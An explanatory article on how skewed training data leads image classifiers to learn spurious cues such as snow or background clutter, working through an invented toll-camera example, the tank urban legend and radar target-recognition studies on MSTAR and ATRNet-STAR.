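# Training-data selection errors in image classifiers, and their financial, legal and reputational costs

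## What does it mean for a vehicle classifier to learn snow?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, the name of one category from a fixed list. Developers gather a training set, a collection of labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Because the classifier learns from these pictures instead of following handwritten rules, it depends heavily on which pictures are in the set. A training-data selection error occurs when developers choose or collect pictures in a way that ties a label to something irrelevant to the task.

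In this invented example, with invented figures, a toll-road operator charges trucks more than cars and wants a camera to tell them apart. A contractor photographs most of the trucks at a mountain depot in January and most of the cars in a lowland town in June, and delivers 1,000 pictures.

| | Snow | Dry road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Cars | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

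Every label is correct, and there are as many cars as trucks. But snow appears in 95% of the truck pictures and 5% of the car pictures, so a program could ignore the vehicles and follow the rule "snow means truck, dry road means car". That rule gets 475 trucks and 475 cars right, or 95% of the 1,000 pictures.

Developers usually check a classifier with a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training. They normally draw these at random from the same collection as the training examples. If the contractor sets aside 200 of the 1,000 pictures this way, the test set should contain about 95 trucks in snow, 5 trucks on dry road, 95 cars on dry road and 5 cars in snow. The snow rule gets about 190 of them right, which is 95% again, though the random draw may shift the score by a point or two.

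The same rule scores 0% on trucks on dry road and on cars in snow. On a road where half the traffic is trucks and snow is unrelated to vehicle type, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If a share *s* of the pictures have snow, the rule is right about the trucks in snow (*s*/2 of all pictures) and the cars on dry road ((1 − *s*)/2), which add up to one half for any *s*. In July, when there is no snow, it calls every vehicle a car.

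### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

The vehicle's shape is a core feature because it makes the label "truck" true. Snow is a background feature, meaning something in the picture outside the object the classifier should name. In *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), core features belong to the label and stay the same between training and use, while a picture's other attributes may appear in different proportions.

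A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably where the system is used. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used the word in a causal sense. More papers used it for correlations that fail on new data (126), are irrelevant to the task (104), are harmful (80) or are ones a human would not use (53), and a paper could count under more than one heading.

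These criteria mostly agree for the toll camera, but they can conflict. On a mine road where only trucks ever drive in snow, the snow rule would keep working for years, even though snow would still be irrelevant to what a truck is. If a road-maintenance department wanted the same pictures sorted by road condition, snow would be the core feature and the vehicle would be the distraction. Under the task-dependent definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), any correlation between the target and an irrelevant feature is spurious, however strong it is. Steinmann and colleagues criticise the earlier definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024), which requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. The criticism seems right, because if the contractor had photographed every truck in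 snow and every car on dry road, snow would predict the label perfectly in the training set and would be no more relevant than before.

In that extreme case, the pictures could not show whether "truck" meant the vehicle or the snow. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) makes the general point that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. Someone who knows what the classifier is for has to specify the stable feature.

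A spurious correlation can also exist in the traffic itself. If trucks keep crossing a pass in winter while most car drivers stay at home, a random sample of the traffic there will link trucks to snow. Steinmann and colleagues call such a link world-induced. They would call the contractor's link sampling-induced, because it comes from where and when the photographs were taken. Both kinds can mislead a classifier, and even a representative sample from the pass would be poor training data for a camera over a lowland motorway.

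A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and scores well on data collected in the same way as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by which data they work on, and the same categories apply to vehicle classifiers. A rule that labels anything with a wheel a truck fails on the training set itself. A rule that memorizes the training pictures and their labels works on the training set but fails on new pictures from the same collection. The snow rule works on both but fails on pictures collected differently. Only a rule about the vehicle, which is what the operator intended, works on all of them.

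Researchers demonstrated this with a toy network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned to sort by location, so its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for position. Sorting by shape would have worked equally well on the original test, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

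To say that a classifier has "learned snow" is therefore to make a claim about how its output depends on the snow, and that is something one can measure. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, whose test material includes UrbanCars, a set of vehicle pictures with a misleading background and a misleading second object, compare the classifier's score for its chosen label on the original picture and on a copy without the cue:

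Δ = score(original) − score(copy without the cue)

A positive Δ means that the classifier relies on the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "truck" scores 4.0 in snow and 1.5 after someone edits the snow out. Then Δ is 2.5, and the classifier relied on the snow even if "truck" still scores higher than "car". Reliance varies in degree. The pure snow rule is the extreme, and a real network will usually combine snow and shape.

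Researchers have many names for this, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities that use these names work on the same problem but each mostly cite their own work.

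### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Each of the four cells in the table is a group: all the examples that share a label and a background. The snow rule's accuracy is 100% on trucks in snow and on cars on dry road, and 0% on the other two groups. The overall figure is the average of these, weighted by the size of each group:

0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% + 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% = 95%

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *NeuronTune* (2025) defines it as the minimum of Acc(*f*, *D*<sub>g</sub>) over all groups *g*, where *f* is the model and *D*<sub>g</sub> is the set of test examples in group *g*. The snow rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%. An imaginary classifier that uses only vehicle shape and is right 93% of the time in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 93%. But it scores two points lower than the snow rule on the random held-out test,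 so a developer who relies on that test alone will wrongly install the snow rule.

Worst-group accuracy matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In one common form, only the proportions of the groups change. Overall accuracy is then still a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all the traffic comes from the worst group. This lower bound does not apply to conditions outside the table, such as trucks on sand. Yang and colleagues treat attributes missing from training altogether as a separate problem.

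In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used a data set they had built, called Waterbirds, with the same 95-to-5 split of backgrounds inside each class. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. The classes are unequal in size, unlike those of the toll set. The largest group, landbirds on land, makes up 73% of the training pictures by the count of Yang and colleagues. A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but an accuracy of 60.0% on the worst group.

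That 60.0% is well above zero, so the network had learned something about birds as well as about water. How much a network learns about birds depends on its training. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, got 88.8% on ordinary test data and 32.2% on the worst group. They trained their networks from scratch, whereas Sagawa and colleagues started from a network already trained on other pictures, which probably explains a good part of the difference. The few exceptions in the training set matter too. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training reached 64.9% on the worst group when the usual 95% of training pictures matched bird to background, and 46.4% when all of them did. In the toll example, the 50 exceptions are likewise the only evidence in the training set against the snow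 rule.

### Five faults that look similar

Wrong labels are the fault easiest to distinguish from a spurious correlation. If an annotator marks thirty pickup trucks as cars, correcting those thirty labels fixes the problem. The contractor's labels are all correct already, so checking them again would change nothing. A data set can have both faults, though. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes an odd pattern in its worst-group results to a known mistake in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". Wrong labels can also create a spurious correlation, for instance if an annotator labels every snow-covered vehicle a truck.

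If the contractor instead delivers 950 trucks and 50 cars, with snow equally common behind both, the set has a class imbalance, meaning too few examples of one class. The rule "always truck" scores 95% on it, the same overall accuracy as the snow rule on the earlier set of 500 trucks and 500 cars. Measuring accuracy by class reveals the problem with "always truck", which gets 100% of trucks right and 0% of cars. The same check does not reveal the problem with the snow rule, which gets 475 of 500 trucks and 475 of 500 cars right, or 95% of each. Detecting that failure requires splitting the pictures by background as well as by label.

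Yang and colleagues formalise the separation by factoring a classifier's prediction into a term for the core features, a term for the attributes and a term for how common each class is. In the 1,000 images, the class term is even because half the pictures show trucks, but the attribute term is badly skewed. If we ignore the core features for simplicity, snow is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as common among trucks as in the whole set, but only 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 times as common among cars. Seeing snow therefore shifts the odds from even to 19 to 1 in favour of "truck". With no spurious correlation, both ratios would be 1. Real sets often have several skews at once, and Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under both spurious correlation and class imbalance.

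Overfitting, or memorising the training set, shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy. A network that has memorised the dents and number plates of 800 vehicles will score near 100% on those and much worse on the 200 it has not seen. The snow rule scores 95% on both sets, so it shows no gap. But a large network can use snow to classify most of the pictures and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues saw this kind of result on Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst group was 100% in training and 60.0% in the test. Delzer and Bender warn that a handful of counterexamples may fail to prevent a shortcut because the network can overfit them.

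Leakage, where information from the test set gets into training, is harder to distinguish from learning snow because it also inflates the held-out score. If the contractor filmed each vehicle in a burst of ten frames and then split the frames at random, the same truck would appear in both the training and test sets, and a network could recognise it by its rust. Keeping all frames of a vehicle on the same side of the split prevents this. The network can still rely on snow, however, because the trucks it has never seen are also photographed in snow.

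Drift is a different problem, in which the world changes after training. Suppose the contractor had photographed trucks and cars fairly in every season, and two years later manufacturers brought out a delivery truck with a car-like body. The training set would have been adequate when it was collected, whereas the snow classifier was defective from the day it was finished. An operator could easily confuse the two problems, because a camera that goes into service in January and gets worse in April appears to be failing because conditions changed. The thaw is a distribution shift, but it only exposes a rule the network already had, and retraining on another thousand pictures from the same depot and town would produce the same rule again.

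### From the photographs to the toll bill

On the toll road, the harm develops in five steps. The contractor selects skewed training data, the network learns to use snow as a shortcut, the classifier passes its held-out test, the camera system misclassifies vehicles in use, and someone bears the consequences. The operator collects only the car toll from every truck in July, and it overcharges every car driver after a January snowfall.

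None of these steps makes the next one certain. A network trained on skewed pictures may still learn the vehicle's shape, although training tends to favour the cue that is easier to learn. A test with equal numbers of pictures from all four groups would have shown that the snow rule was right only 50% of the time, and stopped it from being installed. A camera on the mine road might never fail, and an operator who notices the odd bills within a day can refund them. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Waterbirds, for example, documents the skewed selection, the shortcut, the good average score and the failure on rare groups in the laboratory, but it provides no evidence about who loses money or who has to pay.

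## Has this happened to real vehicle classifiers?

The best-known story about a vehicle classifier that learned the background instead of the vehicle involves tanks. In a common version, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network classifier on photographs of woods with and without camouflaged tanks. It correctly sorted both the training photographs and others the researchers had held back. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that all the researchers' photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without tanks came from sunny days.

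This story is probably not true. If it were, it would be a real case of the toll camera's problem, including the held-out test that the bad classifier passes. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects about twenty retellings, which differ in almost every detail. When the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in 1992, the tanks were in the sun and the empty woods were under cloud. In another writer's 1998 version, the tanks were under cloud and the woods were in the sun. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that two rolls of film had come out of development with different brightness. In a 2012 textbook, the cause was the difference between morning and afternoon shadows. In a 2002 university lecture, the network was steering unmanned tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, and they fired at everything or at nothing.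 One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

### The search for a source

The lack of a source is stronger evidence against the story than the contradictions, because details drift in true stories too. When a writer does give a reference, it leads to another retelling, usually a recent one, that cannot be traced further. Kaufman (2015) reports the same problem in *Detecting Tanks*. He noted that even the earliest versions he found described the story as a legend or possibly apocryphal, that it flatters listeners by letting them feel cleverer than the experts, and that nobody from such a project had come forward to correct the record. He had also assumed that the events would have to fall only five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that point in 2017 after a reader sent him a 1964 paper that looked like a possible origin.

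Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall wrote that paper about a layered classifier they built at Philco-Ford to find tanks in aerial photographs. Neither the paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The team processed the photographs with a filter that keeps edges and discards overall brightness, so Gwern doubts that their classifier could have sorted pictures by how sunny they were.

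The most likely origin of the legend is a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in a 2013 email that about fifty years earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said to the speaker that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say whether anyone had checked this.

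Gwern combines the two accounts and suggests that Fredkin put his question to Kanal and Randall, people in the room repeated it as a good criticism, and after enough retellings people described the possible flaw as an actual one. In this reconstruction, secrecy and a change of funding then kept the researchers from publishing anything that would have contradicted the rumor. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he remembered a trained "random net", whereas Kanal and Randall calculated their weights by statistical methods. Even if the reconstruction is wrong, there is reason to doubt the legend because no first-hand report has appeared in about sixty years.

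### How the legend became a fact

In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Kaufman found that Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words in a book that year, but without "the legend of". This small change in wording made the story read as a real event.

Twenty-five years later, the tank story appeared in professional security advice, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on learning systems that Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis (2017) wrote for NCC Group, a security consultancy. They write that US Army researchers wanted to pick out Russian tanks, and that their system gave excellent results on the test pictures but did not work at all "in real life" because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days. They give no hint that the story is doubtful, and their chapter on defences uses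 it again as an example of how hard it is to know what a complex model is responding to. Their advice to choose training data carefully is sound even if the story is false, but a client who wanted to know how likely such a failure is would believe that an army had already suffered one.

Gwern also claims that selection errors seldom ruin systems in actual use. If they were a common and serious problem, he argues, people would cite real examples instead of a fifty-year-old fiction. The challenge is fair, but organisations have little reason to publicise a classifier that failed, so a shortage of public examples is weak evidence that failures are rare. Gwern also gives technical reasons why a modern network would be unlikely to repeat the tank mistake. For instance, developers now routinely even out the brightness of their pictures or vary it at random during training. This would remove a difference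 between sunny and cloudy days, but not one caused by snow, which also changes the texture of the ground and hides its markings.

### Wolves, huskies and the origin of the snow

Retellings of the tank story involve clouds, shadows, forests and film, but no snow. There is no known dated report of a fielded system that classified vehicles by the snow in their images. The snow detail most likely comes from an experiment on dogs.

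In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by identifying the parts of a picture that contributed most to it. To test whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, they deliberately trained one on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It was a simple statistical classifier whose input was the output of an early layer of a network that Google had already trained on other pictures. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

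The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

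| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The first column should worry a toll operator more. These students knew about spurious correlations, and both errors they saw suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, yet fewer than half mentioned snow and more than a third trusted the classifier. The improvement in the second column is large but harder to interpret. The same students answered twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. The researchers also call the sample small.

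Ribeiro and colleagues built this classifier to learn snow, so the experiment doesn't show how often networks do so by accident. That detail tends to be left out when the story is retold, as the word "legend" was. Gwern quotes a 2017 article in which a network meant to tell dogs from wolves simply turns out to have learned snow and grass.

### A measured case in radar

The vehicle case with the best evidence comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving aircraft receives into a picture of the ground, even at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark shadow where the radar beam did not reach. Both are surrounded by clutter, the returns from the ground and vegetation.

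In the 1990s the US Department of Defense's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced a collection of radar pictures called MSTAR. Its standard test has ten classes, including tanks, armored personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar pictures still use MSTAR. The best networks score close to 99% on it.

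The standard MSTAR test is easy. Developers train on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on pictures taken at 15 degrees. The vehicles stand at the center of the picture on open grass. MSTAR covers three grassland sites, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the public pictures come from one of them, and that vehicle and background are correlated. For some vehicles, the surrounding ground looks similar in the training and test pictures, so a network can score well by recognising a patch of grass. Photographing a vehicle in the same spot for both training and testing is enough to cause this, even without a change of season.

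Whether networks do use the grass is a separate question. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network that scored 98% on the standard test. Using an existing map of the target, shadow and clutter in every test picture, they painted one or two of these regions black and ran the network again without retraining it. The table gives its accuracy for five of the ten vehicles and the average for all ten.

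| Vehicle | Whole picture | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Only clutter visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR70 (personnel carrier) | 100% | 29% | 98% | 70% |
| BRDM2 (armored scout car) | 99% | 88% | 13% | 37% |
| T72 (tank) | 97% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| ZSU (air-defence vehicle) | 99% | 4% | 72% | 4% |
| ZIL (truck) | 97% | 97% | 74% | 97% |
| All ten | 98% | 27% | 65% | 23% |

The BTR70 result is the closest in this data to a classifier that has learned to recognize snow instead of vehicles. The network identified 70% of the BTR70 pictures from the surrounding ground alone, but only 5 or 6% when just the vehicle was visible. Belloni and colleagues attribute the network's high score on this vehicle to matching background clutter in the training and test pictures.

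The truck's 97% probably means less, though it looks even more striking. The researchers suggest that the network may answer "ZIL" when it is uncertain, and that default would be right for every truck however little of the picture was left. Without the truck, the clutter-only average falls from 23% to about 14%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. So clutter alone identifies one or two of these vehicles and is nearly useless for most of the others.

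Clutter still mattered for the rest. When the researchers blacked it out and left the target visible, average accuracy fell from 98% to about a third. The network needed both target and clutter to recognise the T72 reliably, for example. It never recognised the T72 from clutter alone, and it recognised only 16 or 17% of the T72 pictures when the clutter was gone.

### Dividing the credit

When regions work together like this, hiding one at a time gives a confusing account of how much each contributes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it, offers a way to divide the credit. Imagine starting with a black picture and revealing the target, the shadow and the clutter one after another. There are six possible orders. In each order, one notes how much accuracy rises when the clutter appears, and the average of the six rises is the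 clutter's Shapley value. If *v* is the accuracy with the listed regions visible, and T, S and C are target, shadow and clutter, this comes to:

φ(C) = ⅓[*v*(C) − *v*(nothing)] + ⅙[*v*(TC) − *v*(T)] + ⅙[*v*(SC) − *v*(S)] + ⅓[*v*(TSC) − *v*(TS)]

The averages of Belloni and colleagues supply every term except the accuracy on a fully black picture, for which 10% is a reasonable assumption with ten classes. For the clutter the sum is

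⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) ≈ 33 percentage points.

The same calculation attributes about 41 points to the target and 14 to the shadow. Together with the share from the ground around the vehicles, these add up to the 88 points between chance and the network's full score. By this measure, the ground accounts for more than a third of the network's accuracy above chance.

There are two reasons to treat the 33 points as an upper estimate of the shortcut. First, nearly 22 of them come from the last term, the jump from 33% to 98% when clutter returns to an otherwise complete picture. A vehicle surrounded by solid black is unlike anything in the training set, and a network may fail on it because it looks strange, even if it never used the grass to tell vehicles apart. Second, some radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and they show up in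 the picture outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues point out that these echoes carry information about the height of the vehicle's parts. Part of what is marked as clutter on the map is therefore evidence about the vehicle. They say that separating this evidence from the shortcut would require pictures with the same kind of region map but no correlation between vehicle and background.

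### The study that found no role for clutter

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper in the archive of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reaches the opposite conclusion. It acknowledges earlier work in which networks classified MSTAR targets solely from clutter, but reports a network that used only the target. Its evidence is a set of heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that most influenced a network's answer, supported by results from LIME and SHAP.

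Both results could be right if the pictures were cropped differently. MSTAR pictures are 128 to 193 pixels wide at a resolution of 30 centimeters, so a vehicle six to ten meters long covers only a small part of one. Many developers crop the pictures before training, and a tight crop leaves the network little clutter to use. A finding that the network ignores clutter would then be due more to the crop than to the network. The abstract of the Fraunhofer paper gives no crop size, so this explanation is only a possibility.

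The networks may also differ, and there is some direct evidence of this. Belloni and colleagues trained a second network without data augmentation, which in their MSTAR work means shifting the vehicle to a random position each time a picture is used in training. They then slid a small black square across the test pictures and recorded where it most disrupted classification. The second network seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle for four of the ten vehicles, compared with two for the network trained with shifted pictures. So the way developers train a network can change how much it depends on the background, even with the same pictures and architecture. On ordinary test pictures, however, the two networks' accuracy differed by only about three percentage points.

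The choice of test also affects whether a network's reliance on the background is visible. With the sliding square, the most important area for the T72 was its turret, which would suggest that the network recognises tanks by their turrets. In the masking test, however, a closely related network failed on five out of six T72 pictures once all the ground clutter was removed. Both findings can be true, because the small square hides too little of the ground at a time to matter, while the mask removes all of it. A network can therefore need the ground even when its heatmap highlights the vehicle. The sliding square did reveal the problem for the BTR70 and the BRDM2, where covering the ground did more harm than covering the vehicle.

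The difference in method therefore probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, especially since SHAP and the calculation above rest on the same principle. Differences in cropping and training seem at least as likely to be causes. On MSTAR, the masking results are better evidence than the heatmaps of whether accuracy depends on clutter, because they measure accuracy directly. The claim that clutter plays no role holds at most for the one network the Fraunhofer researchers examined.

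### What newer collections changed

Changing the background between training and testing is one way to stop a network from using it to identify vehicles. Belloni and colleagues also used a data set of this kind from Cranfield University in Britain. It contains radar pictures of model tanks and a model armored vehicle, about a meter and a half long, taken in a laboratory at three different times with a different background each time. All the pictures from one period go into either the training set or the test set. The network trained with augmentation scored 92% on this set and the one trained without it scored 79%, compared with 98% and 96% on MSTAR. The laboratory test also changed the direction of the gun turrets, and its augmentation included artificial noise, so the larger gap can't be attributed to the background alone. But it is consistent with the suspicion that matching backgrounds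 raised the weaker network's score on MSTAR.

ATRNet-STAR is a much larger attempt at a replacement. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used drones to take radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a sandstone area, a woodland and a patch of bare soil. They varied the position of the vehicles in the city and at the factory, and placed them off-center in the pictures. They used two radar bands and angles from 15 to 60 degrees. Collection took eight people six months, and labeling took 14 annotators and two inspectors about four more months. The dataset has 194,324 pictures, more than ten times MSTAR's 14,557, but nearly every picture is counted twice, in two different projections.

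The important change for the problem of learned backgrounds is that all 40 types appear in the city, at the factory and on the sandstone, so recognising the background in those scenes does not help a network identify the vehicle. The team recorded only 11 of the 40 types in the woodland and on the bare soil, so a network could rule out 29 types from the trees alone. These two scenes make up less than a tenth of the pictures, so the effect on overall accuracy is probably small, but it matters to a developer who uses the set to study shortcuts.

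The team recorded the conditions of every picture, so they could change one condition at a time between training and test. They ran ten classification methods on each split, and the table shows the best result.

| What changed between training and test | Training pictures | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% |
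| Downward angle of the radar | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Scene, from simple to complex | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 18,636 | 29.0% |

Differences in training-set size cannot explain most of the decline, although fewer examples normally mean lower accuracy. The test with new polarizations used as many training pictures as the test with new downward angles, but its score was almost twice as high.

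In the scene test, the networks trained on sandstone and bare soil and then had to recognise vehicles in the city, at the factory and in the woodland. The method with the best score on the random split, 96.4%, scored 19.5% on this test, and 2.7% in the woodland. This is better described as a failure to cope with unfamiliar surroundings than as another case of the snow rule, because the training scenes contained little information about the vehicle that the networks could use as a shortcut. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to buildings and trees, whose radar shadows and echoes can cover the vehicles. The best method in this test also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, which suggests that confusing the two was part of the problem.

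### A figure that does not belong to ATRNet-STAR

Milligan (2026) reports in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* that a network reached 93% on MSTAR, and that "the same trained network" reached 41% on data that he calls ATRNet-STAR, in which the vehicles are off-center and rotated. Even at face value, this would not be evidence about backgrounds, because Milligan set out to test position and rotation.

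The figure has worse problems, though. Milligan attributes ATRNet-STAR to a 2020 technical report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but the data set that Liu and colleagues describe dates from 2025. *SAR-GTR* (2025), a separate paper that uses the data set, also attributes it to the National University of Defense Technology and describes its contents as civilian vehicles. Milligan's ATRNet-STAR results list ten classes, which are the same ten as MSTAR's, from the T72 to the BTR70. His MSTAR results cover only seven classes, one of which is a geometric reference object instead of a vehicle. A network trained to choose among seven classes cannot give results for ten, so the two sets of results can hardly have come from the same network. The ATRNet-STAR scores for the ZSU are also arithmetically impossible. Precision is 0.33, recall is 0.46 and F1 is 0.47, but F1 is an average of precision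 and recall and has to lie between them.

One possible innocent explanation is that Milligan used the MSTAR part of one of the standard tests that Liu and colleagues distribute, which combines their 40 vehicles with MSTAR's ten classes, but this is speculation. He describes the paper as a work in progress. His general warning, that a high score on centered vehicles in open grass is weak evidence of performance elsewhere, is well supported by other work. But the 41% should not be quoted as a result on ATRNet-STAR, nor the drop from 93% as the measured effect of moving and turning the vehicles.

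The tests by Liu and colleagues are better evidence for the effect of viewpoint. When they trained networks on pictures taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees, the best accuracy was 63% at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. When they trained only on vehicles seen from directions between 0 and 60 degrees, the method with the top score on the random split got 12% on views between 240 and 300 degrees, and 47% on views between 300 and 360 degrees, which are next to the training views. These errors come from a gap in the training set and can occur even if no background feature is linked to a label. A toll operator whose contractor photographed every truck from the front would have the same problem with a roadside camera, in any weather.

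## Why does a network learn the snow when the vehicle is in plain view?

Every vehicle in the standard radar test stands at the center of its picture, yet networks still drew on the grass around it. The reason starts with the quantity that training reduces. A classifier gives each label a probability. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label, the usual loss for that picture is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, *w*, to reduce the average loss over the *n* training examples:

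*R*(*w*) = (1/*n*) × [loss(*w*; *x*₁, *y*₁) + … + loss(*w*; *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)]

Here *x* is a picture and *y* its correct label. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe this as the standard approach, known as empirical risk minimization. In the formula, a picture is a grid of numbers, and no term marks which of them belong to the vehicle. Two networks that give the same probabilities on every training picture have the same loss, even if one relies on the cargo bed and the other on the ground.

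### Two cues and their weights

In another invented version of the toll example, a network has only two yes-or-no cues. The road surface matches the label (snow for "truck", dry road for "car") 95% of the time. The vehicle's perceived shape matches it 90% of the time, because distance, dirt and awkward angles make some trucks look like cars. Trucks and cars are equally common, and the cues are independent given the label. For example, a truck's shape is as easy to see in snow as on dry road.

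Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction. It is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "truck" divided by the probability of "car":

log-odds(truck) = ln(0.5/0.5) ± ln(0.95/0.05) ± ln(0.90/0.10) = 0 ± ln 19 ± ln 9 ≈ ± 2.94 ± 2.20

Each sign is positive if the cue points to a truck and negative if it points to a car.

| Ground | Perceived shape | Log-odds of truck | Probability of truck | Share of training pictures |
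|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Truck | +5.14 | 99.4% | 43% |
| Snow | Car | +0.75 | 67.9% | 7% |
| Dry road | Truck | −0.75 | 32.1% | 7% |
| Dry road | Car | −5.14 | 0.6% | 43% |

When snow and vehicle shape point to different labels, the network always predicts the label that matches the snow, and shape affects only its confidence. The network is therefore right 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time once snow is unrelated to the label. If it had used shape alone, it would have been right 90% of the time in both settings.

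A network learns the snow because doing so lowers the average loss, which training is meant to minimize. The loss is 0.325 with shape alone, 0.199 with snow alone and 0.119 with both. More general results support this explanation. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the best possible classifier in its model uses any feature of the surroundings that carries information about the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that the reliance can improve performance on data like the training data.

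If snow agreed with the label only 80% of the time, its weight would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The classifier would then follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would be 90% both in training and in use. In this simple model, the classifier follows snow instead only once snow is more reliable than perceived shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes an experiment with nearly this structure. A network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The digits were also red or green, and the color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training set and 80% in the other. If the parts are equal in size, the weights are about 1.73 for color and 1.10 for shape. The two-cue calculation then predicts 85% accuracy in training and 10% on a test set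 where color agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test set, while one trained on gray digits scored 73.0% on the test set. The first network clearly relied mostly on color, but it probably also used shape a little and memorized some of the training examples.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

In real images, some trucks are clearer than others. Suppose the network gives each vehicle a shape score *z*, which follows a bell curve centered on +*μ* for trucks and −*μ* for cars, with standard deviation *σ*. The log-odds from shape are then (2*μ*/*σ*²) × *z*, so a clear view counts for more than a poor one. With *σ* = 1 and *μ* = 1.28, shape alone is still right 90% of the time, but a truck shape with *z* above 1.15 now outweighs a dry road.

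| Shape cue | Snow agrees with label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy once snow is unrelated | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
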